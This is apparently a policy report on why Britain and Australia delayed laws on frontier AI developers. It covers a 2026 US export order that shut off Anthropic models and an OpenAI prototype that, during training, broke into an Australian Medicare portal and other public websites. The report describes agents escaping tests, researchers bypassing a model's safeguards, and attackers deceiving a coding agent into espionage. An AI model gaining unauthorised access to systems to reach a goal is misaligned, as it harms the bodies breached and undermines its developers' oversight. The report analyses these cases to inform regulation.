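Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025, and PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025) urged her to use the change to deliver the bill. The policy did not change, which suggests that turnover was not the main obstacle. In November a minister told the House of Lords that he could not confirm the timing of any bill (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025)). In December Kendall told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that her priorities were "completely in alignment" with Kyle's and that growth came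 first (the committee's *Work of the Secretary of State* (2025)). Asked what success would look like, she pointed to four AI growth zones, areas where the government encourages data centres, with "billions of pounds of investment".

The government gave a different official reason for the delay. In a written answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* page, it argued that rules on data, competition and equality already apply to AI, and that regulators should deal with "the vast majority of AI systems" at the point of use. The Productivity Commission takes a similar view. But this argument does not explain the missing bill, which concerned only the handful of companies whose systems fall outside that majority.

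The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill but offered sandboxes, which let companies test products under relaxed rules (Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026)). When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him, according to the *Financial Times*, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reported that their own AI agents had escaped from tests or broken into other organisations' systems. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass human control, but it had little chance without government support.

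In the autumn, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, still said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", partly because, he argued, copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), John Buyers of the law firm CMS says Narayan was "overstating the position", since copyright owners can sue a developer but the state does not forbid the training. Existing law was also of limited use in the closest court case. Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image model but dropped the claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

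On 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that his announcement contained no new power, no timetable and "no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). A week later the government tabled an amendment to a cyber security bill. Smith (2026), who opposes the amendment, reads it in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* as allowing ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse, if a model serves an essential business such as an energy company. Those powers would go a long way towards the missing bill. But ministers would first have to consult industry and write further regulations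 (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*), so the amendment alone imposes no requirements on developers.

By the end of November Burnham was telling MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". As a remedy, he wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026). The United States belongs to the G20, and Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

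On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, explained why Britain has no law for frontier developers. The leading companies are American, he said, with Chinese ones some way behind, so Britain might lose access to their models if it passed a law. He thought countries that propose regulation but have "no one to regulate" were as badly off as countries with all the companies and no rules (Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He did not rule out joint action by many countries one day, but said the United States would have to be part of it (LBC's *UK 'cannot put the brakes on AI' using domestic legislation*).

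Reynolds is right that Britain can't stop frontier development by itself, but his argument about access is weaker. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that before October 2026 the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from new models. Britain lost that access without having passed any law. On access for users, Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The EU has binding duties on developers and Britain has none, so the difference of four percentage points is a rough upper limit on how much access Europeans lose because of those duties, and other European laws may explain some of it. Australia can take less comfort from these figures, because a developer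 gives up much more by leaving the EU than by leaving a country of 28 million.

### Why South Korea and Japan went ahead

South Korea depends on American trade and wants data centres as much as other countries do. Its politics were also much less stable than Australia's. The National Assembly still passed the AI Framework Act on 26 December 2024, about three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and twelve days after the assembly impeached him. Members of both main parties supported the Act.

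South Korea's AI Basic Act passed partly because it is largely a law to promote AI. The assembly merged 19 bills into a single act that supports research, data centres and small companies as well as regulating AI, so legislators who voted for the duties also voted to support the industry. The duties are also light. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about US$20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. The strictest rules apply only above the same compute threshold as California's, which American developers had to track anyway.

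South Korea also has large companies, such as Naver and LG, that build general-purpose models. Ministers can consult developers who will still be there next year, and Washington has a harder time describing the law as an attack on American business. Timing may also have helped, because the vote came a month before Trump took office. However, the act took effect a year into his term, and the government did not withdraw it.

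Japan passed its AI act in May 2025, when the government had no majority in the lower house and was negotiating with Washington over tariffs. But the act contains no penalties. It sets up a headquarters under the prime minister to plan AI policy and lets the government investigate harms and give advice. American developers had little reason to object to it, so its passage is almost no evidence of whether Japan could have passed a binding law.

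That leaves South Korea as the only real counterexample among the nineteen countries, apart from France and Germany, which got their rules from the EU. South Korea legislated despite having a smaller economy than Britain, a political crisis and a great deal to lose in trade. It did so by making the law cheap for companies, and a larger fine might well have met more resistance. A single case can't show what causes governments to act, but this one shows that these obstacles need not stop them.

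### The case for waiting, and why frontier developers may be different

Canada's experience is probably the best argument for delay. If Parliament had passed AIDA promptly, Canada would have had a law that was designed before ChatGPT, made no provision for general-purpose models, and still needed its regulations written. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act also left out general-purpose models, and legislators had to add rules for them during the negotiations.

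Even the EU's finished law proved partly premature. The duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. The standards bodies had not finished the technical standards on how to comply, so the Digital Omnibus moved most of those duties to December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. Companies that had prepared for the first date spent money that others were able to put off without loss. Leicht treats the repeated delays as evidence that the European model has faltered.

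A small country also has reason to wait because other countries may regulate AI for it. The Productivity Commission pointed out that Australia imports most of its AI, so rules in the larger markets will "by default" affect what Australians get. Researchers disagree about how far this holds for AI. If developers can satisfy Europe with extra paperwork alone, Australians gain little. But Schwab and colleagues cite a reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that a separate version for each market costs too much, so signatories end up following the code worldwide. If so, Australia already gets much of the protection without paying for a regulator.

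Together, these points make a good case against a law covering high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy, like the one the Australian Senate committee wanted. Thousands of businesses, most of them small, would have had to comply, and mistakes in the definitions would have been expensive to undo.

Rules for frontier developers, by contrast, apply to a handful of very rich companies, so a badly drafted rule wastes little money in the rest of the economy. A government can define the rules' scope with a compute threshold, which it can raise by regulation as training methods change. Some of the harms, such as help with a biological weapon, are irreversible, but the Commission's case for relying on negligence and consumer law assumes that money can repair the harm.

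The EU's own postponement supports the distinction. The EU found that it had moved too fast on high-risk uses such as hiring software and delayed those rules, but it left the duties on developers of general-purpose models, including frontier developers, as they were.

Waiting also does not automatically produce the knowledge that its supporters are waiting for, a weakness they seldom discuss. Companies hold most of the evidence about frontier models. OpenAI's prototype broke into an Australian government portal in June 2026, and the government heard about it in September. Ministers would have known sooner if companies had a duty to report incidents, and such a duty would be easy to repeal if it proved useless. It is a sensible answer to the Collingridge dilemma because it would give governments information while the technology is still changing.

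Gaia Marcus, who directs the Ada Lovelace Institute, warned that a wait-and-see policy turns into "whack-a-mole", in which governments chase one problem after another. Britain's attempt to add powers over AI developers to a cyber security bill at a late stage looks like an example. Both Smith, who dislikes the powers, and Polo, who wanted stronger ones, could fairly complain about the process.

The protection Australia already gets from European rules is a stronger argument for delay. It is a good reason for Australia not to invent its own technical requirements. But European rules do not require developers to report incidents to the Australian government or to give Australian testers access, so they are a poor reason to have no law at all.

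### Which explanations fit

Of the explanations for delay, a shortage of technical staff fits the evidence worst. Britain has over a hundred technical experts in its AI Security Institute but no law for frontier developers, while South Korea opened its institute only a month before its assembly passed an AI law. Having too few testers may well make a law hard to enforce, but it did not determine which countries passed one. A shortage of ministers who understand AI may explain more. A *Politico* writer quoted in The Week wondered whether Narayan was the only minister in the British government who did.

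Turnover explains how AIDA died but not why Carney's government didn't revive it. It also seems to explain little of the delay in Britain, where the first deadline passed under the minister who had set it and his successor kept his priorities. Division within the British government is a little more convincing as an explanation, at least recently. Narayan promised in October to legislate wherever necessary, the government then tabled its amendment, and in December Reynolds argued against legislating for developers. Turnover may have mattered more in Australia, where the guardrails lost their main supporter when Ed Husic left the portfolio in May 2025, and his successor dropped them. But the change of minister came just after an election and a few months into Trump's term, so the dates alone can't separate the effects.

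In the British case, fear of losing investment is the explanation with the most direct support, because ministers and their department kept mentioning investment when MPs asked about safety. It is doubtful whether the fear is reasonable. Companies choose sites for data centres mainly for power, land and planning permission, and a duty on anyone selling a model in a country applies wherever the data centre is. A company could still threaten to cancel a project to get a more favourable law. In Australia, OpenAI and the data-centre company NextDC announced their Sydney project in the same week that the government dropped the guardrails. The timing suggests a link, but the government had been moving away from the guardrails for months.

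American pressure probably contributed to the British delay from February 2025. It can't explain why ministers missed a deadline before Trump took office, unless they were anticipating that pressure. Its effect is also almost impossible to separate from that of the fear of losing investment, because the investors are mostly American and the same ministers worry about both. The evidence that lobbying caused delay is weaker still in all of these countries, because public submissions show what companies asked for but not what persuaded anyone.

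Reynolds's remarks show a real belief that one country can't influence developers. South Korea's act shows that this belief doesn't simply follow from a country's size, and Britain has held it while hosting Google DeepMind and seeking powers over developers abroad. Ministers may cite it partly because it is convenient when they have already decided to delay for other reasons.

Britain and Australia both moved towards rules in the autumn of 2026, soon after AI agents had attacked real systems. This timing is consistent with the Collingridge dilemma, since governments waiting for evidence would have acted then, but so would governments that had been avoiding the subject until it reached the front pages. It is similarly unclear whether the policy of trying existing law first explains the delay, because officials in neither country seem to have looked hard for the gap in the law around frontier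 developers before the incidents exposed it.

Better evidence about Australia probably exists in the government's files. A Senate order in February 2026 led to the release of the emails about the cancelled advisory body. A similar order for the advice ministers received on the guardrails between May and December 2025 might show whether officials warned them about trade, investment or the wording of the law.

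## How to assess dependence on foreign developers

When Jonathan Reynolds argued in December 2026 that a law on frontier developers might cost Britain access to their models, he did not say which British services would suffer, or for how long. A government needs to know this before it can decide how much the threat should influence its laws. It can find out by asking four questions about each important service:

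1. Which foreign model does the service use, and what happens to the service without it?
2. Does the model come directly from the developer, through a cloud company, or inside other software?
3. Who can switch it off?
4. How long would it take to replace?

An assessment works better when it starts from an agency's services rather than its contracts. The agency knows which AI subscriptions it pays for, but it may not know that its call-centre software sends recordings to an American model. The software company has the contract with the developer and can change models without telling anyone. Dependence is easier to see when the agency gets a model through a cloud provider, because Amazon, Google or Microsoft runs the developer's model in its own data centres and bills the agency for it.

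Several parties can usually switch off the same service. A developer can retire a model, raise its price or run out of money. *Sovereign by necessity*, a University of Surrey paper (Woodward and Rogoyski, August 2026), describes the leading developers as commercially fragile because they borrow far ahead of their earnings. The developer's government can also order it to stop providing the service. The agency should record whether each party must give notice.

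Replacement time is how long it takes to get a substitute doing the job acceptably, including buying it, approving its security and testing it. A service is exposed if replacement takes longer than the agency can manage without the service. The table applies the questions to an imaginary Australian health agency, using assumed times.

| Service | Route | Who can switch it off | Agency can manage without it for | Time to replace |
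|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | Direct subscription | Developer, US government | 1 month | 1 week |
| Checking claims for fraud | Cloud company's servers in Sydney | Developer, cloud company, US government | 3 days | 2 months |
| Transcribing consultations | Inside an Australian company's software | Software company, developer, US government | 1 week | 6 months |
| Searching the agency's own code for flaws | Developer's restricted programme | Developer, US government | 1 month | No equal substitute |
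| Sorting mail | Open-weight model on the agency's own servers | Nobody abroad | 1 week | Not needed |

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. The US government appears in the other four rows, so a second American supplier would protect the agency from a company's failure but not from a US government order. No such order had been issued before June 2026.

### The order of 12 June 2026

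On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations for defensive security work.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm in Washington, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. According to an article on Mondaq, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, so the deadline would have passed before 9 am on Saturday in Canberra.

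Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including customers who bought access through a cloud company. Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). An Australian customer whose requests never left a Sydney data centre would have lost the models too, so running the fraud-checking service in the table on servers in Sydney does not protect it from this kind of shutdown.

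The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic said that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them. It later tested eight other models, and all could write the one piece of attack code that Fable had produced. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders could check it because the models included a rival's public model and an open-weight Chinese one.

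Access returned in stages. On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not restore access to Fable. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, but at first only on Anthropic's own services (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to wait longer, and Anthropic gave them no date.

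Anthropic had changed the model slightly before it returned, adding a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests than before. The company had worked out this change with the American government, and Australians had to accept it.

### What Australian users lost

Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot (2026) report in *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* that researchers, clinicians and analysts in Australia lost access without warning. They point out that every frontier model hosted in the United States is subject to the same law.

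The June outage probably did little direct harm. Fable had been on sale for three days, so few organisations could have built much on it. Wright (2026), in *A/NZ's Anthropic sovereignty wake-up call*, describes companies in Australia and New Zealand losing tools they "expected to use". Anthropic's other models kept working, so most customers went back to what they had used the week before. The outage doesn't show how Australian services would cope with an order covering all of a developer's models, which would be much harder to handle.

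The next order could also last longer. The June shutdown affected American customers too, which gave Washington a strong reason to settle quickly. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on nationality, according to Mondaq. If developers learn to separate foreigners from Americans, a future order could cut off only foreigners. Because they can't vote in the United States, Washington might have less reason to settle quickly.

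The June order is further evidence against Reynolds's argument, because countries without rules for developers lost access to the models at the same time as countries that had such rules.

### The legal basis, and why it was new

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation. The department had previously used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

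Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in the Export Administration Regulations, concerns exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter nevertheless covered all foreigners, including Australians, and did not specify which military uses it was meant to prevent.

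According to a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, this was the first time the department had treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It was also the first time it had treated using a model over the internet as an export. In opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power to control it.

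The department could argue that some of a model's answers count as "technology", which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein notes that answers containing working attack code, for example, might qualify. The department could also point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that this is unconvincing. Engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States excludes finished programs.

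The essay's legal argument is probably the stronger one, but no court has decided the question. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after access returned. The head of the department's export bureau told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global). The power matters to an assessment of dependence even if it is unlawful, because Anthropic complied with the order within hours and a lawsuit takes months.

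When US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the licence requirement, he reserved the right to reimpose it, according to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI but not Mythos*. The US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first (DW), so it put pressure on more than one company.

In November 2026 the department issued a rule that mostly concerns chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also formally removed an earlier control on model weights, which the Trump administration had never enforced. That left no published test for when a model needs a licence. The January 2025 rule that contained the control would have given preferential treatment to 18 close allies, including Australia, whereas the June letter made no exception for allies.

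The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and four other countries, but exempts many sales to American-owned companies there. A Singaporean agency may therefore need Washington's permission to buy its own chips, while an American cloud company in Singapore may not. Australia is not on the list, but a map of dependence should still include the chips behind any service that an agency runs for itself.

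### The G7 and the "trusted partners"

The leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies that does not include Australia, met in France three days after the order. On 16 June Reuters, citing three diplomatic sources, reported that the leaders were discussing a plan to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models (Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026)). The partners could be countries or companies, and would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences.

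At the G7, President Emmanuel Macron of France said he expected progress within weeks on broadening access. He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared Washington might shut it off at any moment (Stargardter (2026), in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). In their joint statement, the leaders asked officials to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

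ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a digest by an Australian think tank, cites a *Wired* report that the US administration did not intend to exempt G7 allies. The letter of 26 June used the phrase "trusted partners", but in a quite different sense from the one allied governments had meant. Those who regained access to Mythos 5 were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

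Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warned on 3 June that siding with the United States or China does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Nine days later, the order showed this was true for America's allies. Access can also require concessions. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with Washington. Australia already shares intelligence with the United States and may have less to concede, but that did not help it in June.

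### Who outside the United States had Mythos

Anthropic announced the first version, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could repair their systems first.

| Date in 2026 | Access outside the United States |
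|---|---|
| April | Britain's AI Security Institute tests the model. Anthropic reportedly briefs Australian agencies but does not give them access |
| By early June | Anthropic offers access to the EU |
| Early June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries join, including Australian government bodies and companies |
| 12 June | The US order stops all foreign access to the newer Mythos 5 |
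| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns, but only to approved American organisations |
| Early July | Australian agencies still do not have Mythos back |
| October | Anthropic opens its strongest models to more security teams, in several tiers |

Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* reports that the first group had about 50 members besides the American and British governments, and that most were American. Anthropic did not name the countries that joined in June. The *Financial Times* reported a list that included France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and India, and IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ* adds Canada and New Zealand from the same reporting. Singapore and Taiwan are on neither list. iTnews' *Anthropic opens Claude Mythos Preview AI program to Australia* reports that access was "tightly scoped" to organisations that defend critical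 infrastructure or run systems in sectors such as power, water and health. iTnews' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes the October tiers.

It is unclear what Australia lost on 12 June. Australian agencies may have kept the older Preview version of Mythos, because the order named Mythos 5 and not the Preview, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. Information Age reported that the agencies had not regained "Mythos", without specifying the version. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, said it was working with the United States on the implications of frontier models.

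Australia's wait of about two months, from April to June, probably mattered more. The first members found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the early weeks. Australians benefited from much of this without having the model, because Apple and Microsoft were members and sell the same software everywhere. But the first members were unlikely to check software written for a single Australian hospital network or welfare agency. A delay like this therefore leaves a country's own specialised systems most exposed.

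Until June, Anthropic decided which countries had to wait for access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the rules on access as fragmented and ad hoc, with each developer setting its own. OpenAI, for instance, gave the European Commission access to a cyber model that it had otherwise restricted.

### How defenders can lose access while attackers keep it

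Woodward and Rogoyski argue that when a country depends on foreign developers, its defenders can lose access to the best models within days, while its attackers keep models that are nearly as good.

The first half of the argument rests on how few countries control the technology. The United States and China hold about 90% of the computing capacity behind frontier AI, and their developers made all fifty of the highest-ranked foundation models. Woodward and Rogoyski take both figures from the Sovereign AI Index, published in April 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to the index, about 70% of national AI projects involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. So even projects meant to reduce dependence on the United States often rely on American partners.

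Attackers can keep their access by downloading an open-weight model and training away its safeguards, and no government can recall the copy. They can also open ordinary accounts with a developer and lie about what they are doing. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state persuaded the company's coding agent that it was helping to test defences. The agent then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. A ban on foreign users would hardly have stopped this group, which was already lying about its purpose.

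The paper's evidence suggests that "nearly as good" is too strong for hacking, though. In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 recent flaws in a widely used piece of browser software. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the flaws. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5.

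The weaker model could still do damage, because it completed the full attack in one of its ten attempts. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. If each of the weaker model's attempts had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰), about the same as a single attempt with the best closed model. Attempts are also cheap. In a different exercise, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of a full run with an early-2026 model at about £65.

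This calculation slightly overstates the attacker's chances. A model that fails because it can't handle some feature of a network will probably fail there again, and a competent defender would notice repeated attempts. The test network was also weakly defended. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so paying customers would normally get less help from those models than the results suggest.

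The exposure is real, but for now it mostly affects organisations with poor security. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that basic failings, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, still explain most successful intrusions. An agency can protect itself against these by patching its systems and changing default passwords, whether or not it has Mythos.

### An agency that falls back on an open-weight model

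Researchers measure the gap between open and closed models in months. A three-month gap means that an open-weight model now scores what the best closed model scored three months ago. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores to put the gap at about three months for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and about six for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. For cybersecurity alone, the research group Epoch AI estimated six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

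If the hypothetical health agency lost every closed American model on the same day, the drop in quality would be the difference between its fallback and the model it had been using, which is rarely the newest. For example, if security approval takes four months, its staff are already drafting letters with a model about four months behind the best.

| Task | Model in use, months behind the best | Fallback | Fallback, months behind the best | Loss |
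|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | 4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | None |
| Drafting letters | 4 | Ergo | 6 | 2 months |
| Searching code for flaws | 0 | Best open-weight model | 6–7 | 6–7 months |

The agency would lose little or nothing in drafting. The choice between the two fallbacks is mainly political. Australia banned DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, from government systems in February 2025, so an agency can't assume it is allowed to use a Chinese model, even on its own servers.

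Searching code for flaws is different because the agency had the newest restricted model, and because the gap is wider in cybersecurity. The National Cyber Security Centre's tests roughly show what a gap of six to seven months means. The best models completed nearly six times as many attack steps as the best models of eighteen months earlier. At a steady rate, that is about 1.9 times as many after six and a half months. In the July test, the closed models got about 1.7 times as far as Kimi K3. These were different exercises, but both suggest that the fallback would get a little over half as far as the model it replaced. It would find many of the flaws in the agency's code but miss some that a better-equipped attacker could use.

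Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping a copy of the weights, because a government can close a download site as easily as it can close a service. In July 2026, the United States was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. But a stored copy becomes outdated. If the agency replaces it every six months and the download site closes just before a replacement, Kimi would be nine months behind instead of three, and the code-searching model would be more than a year behind.

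The weights are useless without hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 such chips costs US$3–5 billion, or US$30,000–50,000 per chip, including its share of the other equipment. At that price, 64 chips would cost roughly US$2–3 million (A$3–5 million), though a small buyer would probably pay more. One set of 64 could serve only a limited number of staff, so agencies would do better to share several sets. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national system for government and critical infrastructure would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of US dollars.

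The agency also has to set all this up in advance. If it had started looking for chips on 12 June 2026, Fable would almost certainly have been available again before the first one arrived. With the hardware installed and the weights loaded, the agency could switch within hours, provided staff had already tested the new model on real work. Software built around one model often malfunctions with another, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise testing the switch regularly.

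The tests should cover safety as well as quality. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous, and advises setting explicit limits. An agency that runs the model itself has no developer watching for misuse or blocking dangerous requests. The agency would have to restrict which systems the model can reach, record what it does, and be able to stop it.

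## From the Medicare portal breach to a planned regulator

Australia's decision to rely on existing law lasted seven and a half months. On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a compulsory set of "Australian Standards for AI", now called the Australian AI Standards. He warned that inaction would mean "subcontracting our sovereignty and security to the control of foreign ...", according to Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia's AI Future* (2026). The same day he set up an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate the work. Energy, copyright and workplace law belong to different ministers, and the industry department, which had written the abandoned guardrails, could not instruct other departments.

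The July plan was mostly about data centres. In the media release *AI in Australia's interests*, the Prime Minister of Australia said that operators of large data centres would have to underwrite new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, cut their consumption when the grid needs it and use as little water as they can. No company was to train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control. The release mentioned safety only briefly, as one of several requirements that the standards would make easier to check, and proposed no safety duties for frontier developers. SBS reported a broad welcome for the change of direction, along with growing pressure for detail and for action on the risks.

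Ministers followed with a list of consumer safety priorities on 20 July, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The list was mostly old promises. The government had been promising the first item, a digital duty of care, since 2024, and the announcement said the priorities "leverage and accelerate ongoing efforts" (GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (2026)). But Parliament did pass the duty of care in November.

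### What happened in June, and who knew when

By the time Albanese spoke, an OpenAI model had already broken into a government website, though neither he nor, apparently, OpenAI's security team knew it. The model was an internal prototype without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. During training and evaluation, OpenAI had asked it to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. It was supposed to answer from published statistics. When it had trouble finding them, it tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, then gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and researchers use the portal to look up totals.

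OpenAI found the Medicare portal breach only because its agents also attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. After that attack in July, the company went back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" (quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The dates below come mainly from the same article, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in Parliament in November.

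| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the portal | |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 29 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 1 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal had a weakness | 4 |
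| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute know | 4 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 5 |

American accounts date the breach to 18 June because of the time difference. OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 am to an inbox for public tips, which staff check once a day.

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 97 days between the breach and the announcement. For the first 54 days it apparently did not know what its model had done, so better monitoring would have helped but a duty to report would not. For the next 29 days, starting on 12 August, it knew but did not report the breach. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system database* (2026) mentions new Australian laws that require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours. The same deadline, counted from 12 August, would have required OpenAI to report by 15 August,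 26 days before it did.

The government's own fortnight was less embarrassing, but the warning still took nine days to get from one agency's inbox to the AI Safety Institute, which is a long time. A strict reporting deadline for companies is much less useful if nobody is watching for the reports.

### What the models obtained

OpenAI found in a review that its models had reached the websites of four public bodies. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces the company's account.

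| Public body | What the models obtained | Records of individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics; the model also wrote files to the system | Not accessed |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Technical settings, logs and website data behind a public crime map | Not accessed |
| Victorian Department of Health | Technical settings and aggregate survey results, some of which may have been open to the public | Not accessed |
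| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Statistics that appear to have been public already; attempts to get past the access controls failed | Not accessed |

The direct damage was small. The portal holds totals and is separate from the systems that contain people's claims and payments, according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*. Albanese called the direct implications minor but insisted that the incident was serious.

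OpenAI's account of the incident changed. On 10 September it told Services Australia by email that the review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (the passwords or keys that let a person or program into a system). Its public statement of 28 September included credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company may have learnt more in the 18 days between, and it corrected the record itself. But an agency deciding on 11 September how urgently to change its passwords would have relied on the wrong answer. This is probably the best argument from the incident for letting outsiders check a developer's account, and few people in the debate seem to have made it.

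In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response. It cut its research environments off from the live internet, so models in training now use stored copies of web pages, and said its current monitoring would have caught the June activity and alerted staff. It also paused tool-use training for its most capable models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that OpenAI also pledged a task force with independent Australian members and help for organisations that defend critical infrastructure. These measures are sensible, but OpenAI could reverse any of them without breaking an Australian rule.

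### Whether anyone broke the law

Toby Walsh said that Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company" and called its cybersecurity "woeful" for its size, although his university has a sponsorship agreement with OpenAI. Dana McKay, a computing academic at RMIT University, thought that letting the hack go unchallenged would set a poor precedent. She also objected to the word "misaligned", which the industry uses for behaviour that departs from what developers intended, because developers build these models to overcome obstacles.

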